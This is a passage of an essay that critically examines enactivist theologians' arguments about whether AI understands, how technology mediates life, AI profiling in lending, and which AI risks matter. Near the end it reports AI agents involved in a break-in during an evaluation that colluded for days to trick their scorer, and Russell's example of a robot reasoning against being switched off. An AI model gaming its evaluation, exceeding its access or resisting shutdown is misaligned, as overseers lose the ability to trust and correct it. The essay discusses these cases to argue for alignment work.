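The premise about needs explains hunger well, but most conversation is about things that don't affect anyone's survival, such as whether a sonnet has a weak ending. In a note to his article, Fuchs grants that biological self-preservation can no longer explain the specific meanings and norms of the cultural world. He connects them to the body through a person's history, in which emotions such as pride, shame and compassion grow out of earlier embodied experience. This may well be how people come to care about sonnets, but it does not prove that there is no other way to come to care about them.

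A person can also understand the word for a feeling they have never had. A few people are born unable to feel pain, yet they can learn what others mean by the word, when to expect pain and why it matters. They have other needs and feelings to draw on, so their case does not refute the premise. But it shows that understanding can extend well beyond a person's own bodily experience, and nobody has established how much of that experience it requires.

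Some researchers accept that meaning depends on having something at stake and conclude that engineers should build machines that have something at stake. In 2019 Damasio, who is one of them, and Kingson Man proposed robots made of soft materials that would have to regulate their own condition as organisms do. They suggested that such robots might develop an equivalent of feeling. Fuchs rejects this prospect. He says that a machine that really organized and developed itself would no longer be artificial, and that people could at most provide the conditions for life to emerge. That makes "artificial life" a contradiction in terms, but people could still provide those conditions, and any life that emerged would have needs of its own. Fuchs's argument is strong against chatbots, but it cannot rule out every being that people might make.

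Dürr's co-authors are also unclear about how much the premise excludes. In the 2023 paper on deep learning, they set aside for the moment whether AI could develop an entirely different form of cognition, and they allow that there may be different forms of understanding. These remarks fit the modest conclusion that a language model does not understand hunger as a human being does, which few functionalists would dispute. Yet in the same passage, Segessenmann and colleagues follow Fuchs in holding that even the most advanced language models understand us no better than a pocket calculator or a stone does. They cannot maintain this much stronger claim while leaving open whether a machine could understand in some other way.

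They support the stronger conclusion by writing that a simulated body in a virtual space does not feel hunger any more than a simulation of rain is wet, a comparison many critics of AI have used. Simulated rain isn't wet because wetness requires water. But a computer that simulates adding 17 and 25 really does add them, and a simulated chess opponent can really checkmate you, because addition and chess depend on a pattern of steps that can be carried out in any suitable material. Enactivists and functionalists disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic, so the comparison illustrates the enactivist view without giving a reason to accept it. Hunger is probably closer to rain, but understanding a proof seems much more like arithmetic.

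### Everyday common sense

If understanding needs a living body, we might expect language models to fail at things that any child with a body knows. Fuchs wrote in 2022 that AI systems fail on common-sense questions, such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York, and that they lack a sense for anything ambiguous or vague. He also allowed that, with enough training, they might one day simulate an understanding of context.

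Segessenmann and Stadelmann recall that linguists had similar doubts about language, habitually denying that next-word prediction could lead to the command of it that models now have. Dürr's argument does not strictly need models to fail at common sense, but such failures have made it more persuasive, because readers who saw a chatbot fail at a child's riddle could easily believe that it did not understand the words. When a model gets such a riddle right, the argument loses that support and rests on its premises alone.

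Dürr writes in the essay that words cannot fully capture a human understanding of the world, so an enactivist might still expect models to do worst on tasks that involve more than words. But better image processing might remove such a weakness without giving the models a metabolism.

We can therefore learn little about the living body, as Fuchs understands it, from answers to everyday questions, whether right or wrong. Comparing a text-only model with a similar one that had learned by controlling a robot would better test whether acting in the world improves understanding, but both systems would still lack vital embodiment. To test whether vital embodiment matters, researchers would need a prediction about what a system without a metabolism cannot do. Fuchs does not offer one, and he allows that machines may one day simulate feeling, perceiving and thinking perfectly.

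## What Dürr concludes for how society should deal with AI

A machine can change the people who use it whether or not it understands anything. "When we do something with technology," Dürr writes in his essay, "technology always also does something to us." His advice to society starts from this claim, which many philosophers of technology share. They call the process mediation because people perceive the world and act in it through their devices, which affect what they notice and what they can do.

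The standard example is the blind person's cane, which becomes part of the lived body with practice. Its user learns her street through what the cane can detect, which includes steps but not low branches. Hoff and Dürr add that the new possibilities a device creates depend on that device. For example, she can now cross town alone only if she has the cane.

They think tools shape thought as well as perception. A mathematician who has lost her grasp of a theorem may recover it by scribbling on paper, and the grammar people grow up with guides what they want to say before they decide to say it. With AI, Dürr writes, anyone who designs how people interact with a system also designs how those people will have to adapt to it. For example, job applicants who expect a program to read their letters first soon learn to write for the program.

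### Neither neutral tools nor fate

Dürr and his co-authors hold that human nature, technology and culture shape one another, and that none fully determines the others. They therefore reject the idea that tools are neutral and that only the user's intentions count. Hoff and Dürr illustrate that idea with the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people. They also reject technological determinism, the view that technology alone decides how a society develops, and the opposite view that social and economic forces decide everything.

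Few researchers would disagree with this account, and it doesn't specify how much each factor contributes in a given case. Dürr does not always keep to it. In an interview with the Bieler Tagblatt in November 2024, he called technology a potential that can go in different directions depending on who does what with it. He said powerful technology is bad in a dictator's hands and good in the hands of a good doctor. That sounds much like the view that technology is a neutral tool. The two positions are compatible if he means that the user's purpose matters a great deal but is not the only thing that matters. A diagnostic program, for example, may also change the good doctor, because she gets less practice at reading scans herself.

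### Extended intelligence

Segessenmann and colleagues want people to stop describing AI as a standalone intelligence. They would prefer the name "complex information processing", but because "AI" is entrenched, they suggest changing it to "extended intelligence". On this view, algorithms extend human intelligence within systems that include people, machines and their cultural surroundings. Dürr recommends both names in his essay but prefers "complex information processing".

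The term "extended intelligence" is useful in practice because it draws attention to who is responsible. An insurer who tells a customer that "the AI rejected your claim" makes it sound as if nobody at the company decided anything. People who think of the program as extended intelligence will ask whose intelligence it extended, including who ordered it, who chose its training data and who acted on its output. But the term does not divide responsibility among these people, so each can still blame the others. Dürr prefers the name "complex information processing", which leaves people out altogether.

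"Extended intelligence" also sounds like the extended mind, a thesis the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, they counted it as part of his mind. Segessenmann and colleagues explicitly distance themselves from this functionalist reasoning. As enactivists, they think only a living body experiences anything. The cane extends what the blind woman can feel but feels nothing itself, and Otto's notebook likewise helps him remember but doesn't remember anything itself.

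The comparison with a cane fits AI agents less well than some other systems, because agents can take steps on their own that the person who instructed them never considered. It still makes sense to hold that person responsible, since she started the agents and wanted the result. But calling the agents an extension of her intelligence explains little about why they took those steps.

### Money, sex and power

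In their 2023 paper on deep learning, Segessenmann and colleagues give practical guidance largely in the form of questions. They want researchers and citizens to ask who benefits from a system, who controls it, whom it controls and who decided its purpose. They favour design methods in which engineers state the values a product should serve and build it accordingly. They hold that people are responsible for what they do with technology, and ask in which areas society should refrain from using systems whose results nobody can reconstruct.

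The programme differs from most AI ethics in its attention to character. The co-authors don't dispute the value of an ethics of duties or of consequences, but they point out that people also need what they call virtue, the strength to do what they judge to be good. Religious and philosophical communities have long experience in training it. The co-authors take three lasting temptations from the spiritual traditions: money, sex and power. People can also behave well in each of these areas.

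Money drives both the technology and the exaggerated claims about it. A company funded by advertising earns more by holding people's attention and collecting their data, even when this harms them. The co-authors call for better incentives and for virtue in business, but don't say which incentives they mean. Dürr's warning to church ethicists about relationship bots was more specific.

Sex has helped spread many technologies, including video recorders, online payment and fast broadband. People now use image generators to make pornographic pictures of others without their consent or knowledge. Developers can add filters, but determined users find ways around them, so the co-authors also call for an education that forms the whole person, in the German tradition of *Bildung*. That may reduce the number of offenders in the long run, but it doesn't help a woman whose face is in such a picture today.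 She needs a platform that is required to delete it and a court that will hear her case.

The co-authors follow C. S. Lewis, who in 1943 described technology as a power that some people hold over others. Campaigners can aim messages at the weak points of individual voters, and governments can watch whole populations. The co-authors explain what such practices damage using an analysis of autonomy by the philosopher Carina Prunkl, who distinguishes having beliefs and values of one's own from being able to act on them. A manipulated voter still votes as she wishes, but the wish is less her own. The co-authors also think that culture and technology help form everyone's wishes, so they need a way to tell ordinary influence from manipulation, which Prunkl's analysis alone does not provide.

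They doubt that anyone can fully control people through data. They are more afraid that people will come to believe such control is possible and treat one another accordingly.

### A bank and a loan applicant

According to Segessenmann and colleagues, companies already use AI to profile people in lending, among other fields. Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers to estimate the probability that a new applicant will fail to repay, and it refuses everyone above 10 per cent. A nurse who has just moved to the town scores 12 per cent, so the bank refuses her.

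If the estimates are accurate, about 120 of every 1,000 applicants with the nurse's score would fail to repay and about 880 would repay, but the bank refuses all 1,000. The score is accurate for the group but doesn't show whether the nurse herself would repay. This gives a precise meaning to the co-authors' claim that profiles and predictions can never do justice to a person.

A banker would object that loan officers also judge people by the groups they seem to belong to, based on fewer cases and perhaps with more prejudice. A bank has to estimate risk somehow. The co-authors' claim is therefore a weak argument against estimating risk, but it supports the view that the bank owes the nurse more than an estimate. She should get reasons she can understand, a chance to add facts such as her new permanent contract, and a hearing from someone who can change the decision. The co-authors welcome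 European legislation from 2016 that they read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They also warn that the explanations engineers can give for deep learning are often not the kind people need.

Their questions about benefit and control point to a human decision that is easy to miss. Managers, not the model, chose the limit of 10 per cent by weighing the cost of a bad loan against the profit from a good one. With a limit of 13 per cent, the nurse would have got her loan. The bank and its shareholders gain from the system, and borrowers with good scores may gain too through cheaper credit, while the 880 reliable applicants are harmed by its errors.

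Those errors are also hard to find. Biologists can check a program's prediction of a protein's shape in the laboratory. But the co-authors note that such testing has serious consequences where human freedom is at stake. The bank never learns whether the nurse would have repaid unless it lends to some people it would normally turn away.

The bank could have an employee approve every refusal so that people remain responsible. But the co-authors cite research showing that people tend to trust computers more than other people when making decisions. An employee who has two minutes per file, and who must explain her decision only when she disagrees with the score, will probably confirm nearly every refusal. Courage would help her, but her managers set the time limit, so an appeal to character must also be directed at them.

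### What theology adds

A secular ethicist could accept most of this advice. Dürr begins his theology of technology by asking how technology can help people do what they truly want and what makes life better, a question anyone might ask. He thinks theology contributes by keeping this question of the good life open, ultimately in relation to God, and by offering a sober view of human beings as both creative and sinful.

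Someone who takes sin seriously will expect even well-meaning people to misuse a powerful tool, and will doubt that better tools can correct that tendency. In the 2024 interview, Dürr said that AI reproduces human failings such as racism on a larger scale. He also defended the slowness of democracy, because it forces people with different motives to compromise. When the interviewer suggested that an AI-guided system might help against climate change by blocking special interests, Dürr doubted that anyone should manipulate people's wills for a higher goal. The interviewer replied that religions do just that, and Dürr answered that religions offer something worth pursuing, whereas technocrats impose their programme on everyone else. This is too kind to the churches, which have often imposed their own programmes. Dürr had agreed earlier in the interview that Christianity has also been used to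 rule people.

Secular thinkers can reach the same distrust of power without a doctrine of sin, and Dürr and his co-authors want them as partners. They find common ground in the religiously open humanism of the 2023 paper, which Segessenmann and colleagues call "inclusive humanism". They argue that people in Western countries, whatever they believe about God, debate what really matters by talking about what it is to be human. The documentary film *The End of Humanity*, which Dürr co-wrote, includes agnostics and atheists as well as religious speakers. He said that more than 60 institutions in over 20 countries had shown it by November 2024.

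Partners who agree on human dignity may still disagree about how to live. Inclusive humanists could disagree, for example, about whether a widower should talk every evening to a chatbot that imitates his dead wife. The co-authors leave such questions to public debate.

### Memory, intellect and will

In their 2025 essay, Hoff and Dürr propose a more explicitly Christian standard. They accept other religious and secular approaches as legitimate but deny that any approach is free of values. They base their own on Augustine, the North African bishop (died 430). In *De Trinitate*, he found a likeness to the Christian God, one God in three persons, in the human mind's memory, intellect and will.

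Hoff and Dürr connect memory, intellect and will with time. Through memory people hold on to the past, through intellect they understand what is present to them, and through will, which Augustine also calls love, they reach for a future good. For example, a man who wonders whether to move back to his home town remembers his childhood there, sees what the town is like now and longs for a certain kind of life. If he refuses to see how the town has changed, he bases his wishes on misleading memories. He becomes himself by bringing the three faculties into harmony, rather than being a finished self who happens to have them. For Augustine, people can fully achieve this harmony only in God.

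According to Hoff and Dürr, modern thinkers gradually lost sight of the intellect, the power of insight that Dürr denies to machines. They hold that people receive insight as a gift of grace, since nobody can force herself to understand. Without the intellect, they argue, memory shrinks to stored data and will to bare choice. Hoff and Dürr trace two modern errors to this loss: technological determinism, the view that people are products of their past whom others can predict from data, and the belief that people are free choosers with neutral tools. They admit that they draw these positions very roughly. Readers can reject both errors without relying on Augustine, as the 2023 paper on deep learning does.

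They draw on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler to explain how technology affects memory. Stiegler built on Edmund Husserl's analysis of hearing a melody. A listener keeps the last few notes in mind while she hears the present one, or she would hear only separate sounds. The next day she can recall the tune. Stiegler adds that a recording brings it back even after she has forgotten it, and that recordings, notebooks and databases in turn affect what people hear and recall. These technologies can support living memory or overwrite it.

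A photo album illustrates the difference. Someone who puts an album together selects pictures that do justice to the highs and lows of her life, and the album may later help her see that life as a whole. Software that stores everything and selects by other criteria may keep reminding her of events she would do better to work through and forget, while she forgets more important ones. For Dürr, technology enlivens people when they make it their own and gain new insight and desire from working with it, but drains them when it takes over that work. Which effect it has depends largely on the practices around it, such as keeping a diary or taking part in worship.

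This is plausible, but Hoff and Dürr offer no measurements, and an automatically chosen photo can also remind someone of a forgotten friend. Psychologists could test the claim by comparing how people tell their life stories after using each kind of album for a few years.

Stiegler compared technology to a drug that can heal or poison, and he left open which it will do. Hoff and Dürr find this too tragic. In Genesis, Adam and Eve cultivate the garden before the fall, so the two theologians conclude that technology was good in origin and that its destructive effects came later. They call an artefact sacramental if it leads human desire towards God, and idolatrous if it encourages rivalry and self-worship. A secular partner can share the worry about rivalry but not the whole standard, and even a believer may struggle to apply the standard to a spreadsheet. It probably works better for judging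 how people live with a device than for judging the device itself, because so much depends on the surrounding practices. Much of the scheme seems to come from Hoff, who had already called for a trinitarian anthropology and for revising the view of technology as a mere instrument in *The Gift of Intelligence and the Sacramentality of Real Presence* (2024).

### Mindless tools and the risk from AI

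Dürr and his co-authors also use their view of the human being to decide which dangers of AI deserve attention. Segessenmann and colleagues describe a dispute between people who want to reduce present harms and people who put the survival of humanity first. Anyone who expects a machine to intend to wipe out humanity will spend money on preventing that before addressing ecological or social problems. The co-authors think their account of the living body removes the reason for this priority, because a system without needs wants nothing and so will not intend harm. They find it more realistic to worry that AI systems could have catastrophic effects as "powerful (but mindless) tools".

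In the 2024 interview, Dürr similarly said that stories of an AI takeover distract from the real problems, which concern resources, ecology and practical ethics. He granted that systems able to take on and solve problems independently would change a great deal, but he thought they were far off and didn't see another big leap coming. That forecast is now outdated, since the AI agents of 2026 can work on problems independently.

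The argument also has a gap that does not depend on forecasts. To do harm, a system needs only to pursue a goal, meaning that it steers towards an outcome and finds another way when something blocks it. A chess program can take your queen without any desire to win. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarized an August 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation had worked together for days to trick the program that scored them. Explaining the damage or preventing the next case does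 not require settling whether those agents felt anything.

The co-authors can accept more of this reply than their description of AI as a tool suggests. They grant that technical artefacts have a form of agency that people cannot fully predict or control, and that the design of current systems cannot fully prevent harmful "rogue" outputs. They are right that sentience is the wrong thing to fear, and many researchers who worry about losing control of AI would agree. They are also right that harms like the nurse's refusal deserve attention now, and that developers and operators must answer for what their agents do.

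AI systems' lack of needs makes alignment, the work of getting these systems to pursue the goals people intend, more urgent. A capable system to which nothing matters has no conscience to appeal to.

### Which laws?

These texts offer legislators little specific guidance. Segessenmann and colleagues mention the European right to an explanation and bans on facial recognition, and call for political and legal measures in general terms. In the interview, Dürr expected deregulation after the 2024 American election and said it would cause problems, though he added that he was no expert. He called Amazon's use of algorithms to rate its workers catastrophic for their working conditions, and he was uneasy about police using AI to assess how dangerous someone is. He did not say whether lawmakers should ban such ratings, limit them or give workers a say in them.

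Other theologians have been more specific. Peter G. Kirchschläger, an ethicist and theologian, has proposed an international regulatory authority at the United Nations and wants classrooms without AI (interviewed in Kromp, 2026). People can argue for or against such proposals in a way they cannot with a general call for humane technology.

Dürr could reply that a society first has to agree on what it wants and that the details belong to the democratic process he defends. A theologian can reasonably leave the details to others, but what he and his co-authors say about profiling commits them to some of those details. If a bank owes the nurse reasons and a hearing from someone who can overrule the score, the law probably has to require both, because a bank that provides them voluntarily bears costs that its competitors avoid.
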